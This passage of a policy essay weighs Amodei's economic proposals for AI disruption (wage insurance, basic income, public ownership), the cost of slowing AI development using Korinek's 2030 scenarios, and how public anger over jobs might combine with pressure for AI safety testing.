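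Amodei proposed several of these policies together in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, three months before he called for a slowdown. He wanted tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, the government could pay a basic income out of taxes on AI companies or capital gains, or give everybody an account that holds capital.

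Wage insurance is expensive for the kind of workers the Citrini memo describes. Replacing all the pay its product manager loses would cost $135,000 a year. A scheme that paid half the difference, up to $20,000 a year, would cost much less, but she would still lose her house.

Protecting jobs might also preserve the skills people would need to take over if they ever switched an AI system off, but only if the protected workers still do the work themselves.

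A less obvious drawback of public ownership is that it would give voters a direct financial reason to oppose a pause in AI development. If a public fund owned a fifth of AI companies that were together worth $5 trillion, a pause that reduced their value by 30 per cent would cost the fund $300 billion, or almost $900 for each American. The government could weaken this incentive by having the fund hold shares in the whole economy, so that AI companies made up a smaller part of its holdings.

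Two of Amodei's less noticed proposals address gradual disempowerment better than any policy in the table. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic law enforcement, so that a government would still need people who can refuse an order. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. Both would be useful even if AI progress were slow, and neither would reduce growth much.

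### Growth to pay for transfers, or time to make AI safer

Amodei wrote in June that fast growth should provide the tax base for shared prosperity, and in September that AI companies must slow down. These views are partly compatible because he expects progress to seem fast even after a slowdown. Firms will also need years to adopt existing models. Mowshowitz expects that shifting effort from new abilities to alignment would even increase sales, because companies could use the results more widely.

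A large slowdown would still reduce output. The 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues give an idea of who would bear the loss. The figures below follow from their estimates, with output without AI set at 100, of which workers would receive 60.

| | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 108.3 | 132.4 |
| Workers' income | 60.8 | 59.8 |
| Income of owners of capital | 47.5 | 72.6 |
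| Unemployment | 4.6% | 11.9% |

If slower development moved the economy from the extreme scenario to the substantial one, output would be 18 per cent lower, but workers as a group would earn slightly more and far fewer would be unemployed. Owners of capital would bear the whole loss. However, workers as a group would be better off in the extreme scenario if the government gave them only about 4 per cent of the owners' additional income.

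So whether growth and safety conflict depends on politics. People concerned for workers have an economic reason to prefer the faster path only if they trust the government to tax the owners. The comparison leaves out cures that a slower path would delay. The two scenarios also differ in how widely firms use AI as well as in what it can do, so a slowdown at the leading laboratories alone would have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

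The tax and the slowdown are also both hard to enforce, because investors and developers can move to countries without them. An international register of large data centres would help tax officials find the machines and help inspectors find out who was training new models.

### What anger over jobs would produce

About 40 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, according to a Pew survey reported in the L.A. Times article *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring 'large-scale job displacement'*. Voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, banned data centres, and hundreds of protesters marched on AI companies' offices in San Francisco with signs that read "Stop the AI race". Amodei thinks the hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic fears.

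Such anger may be more useful politically than fear of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost work or damaged relationships. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, and survey answers may not predict votes. But unions and groups that campaign about extinction have already formed an alliance. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did ControlAI and Pause AI.

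The rules angry workers are most likely to demand would do little about dangerous models. A law that stops a hospital from replacing receptionists with AI does not affect an agent in a laboratory's test environment. A local ban on data centres mostly moves construction to another town. If enough towns passed bans, computing power would become scarce everywhere, but the richest laboratories could outbid hospitals and small firms for what was left. The spread of useful AI might then slow more than the development of new models.

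National rules could do better if they covered both economic disruption and loss of control. For example, one bill might combine wage insurance with compulsory testing of AI models and win votes from legislators who care about only one of the two concerns. Unions would have to keep supporting inspections that don't save jobs, and safety groups would have to accept some worker protections that don't improve AI safety.

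The timing could also go wrong. If employment stays as high as Smith found it, the anger may fade before any bill passes. If layoffs come quickly, Congress may send out money and leave the testing rules for later. That would be a reasonable response to the layoffs, but it could remove much of the public pressure to regulate the laboratories.
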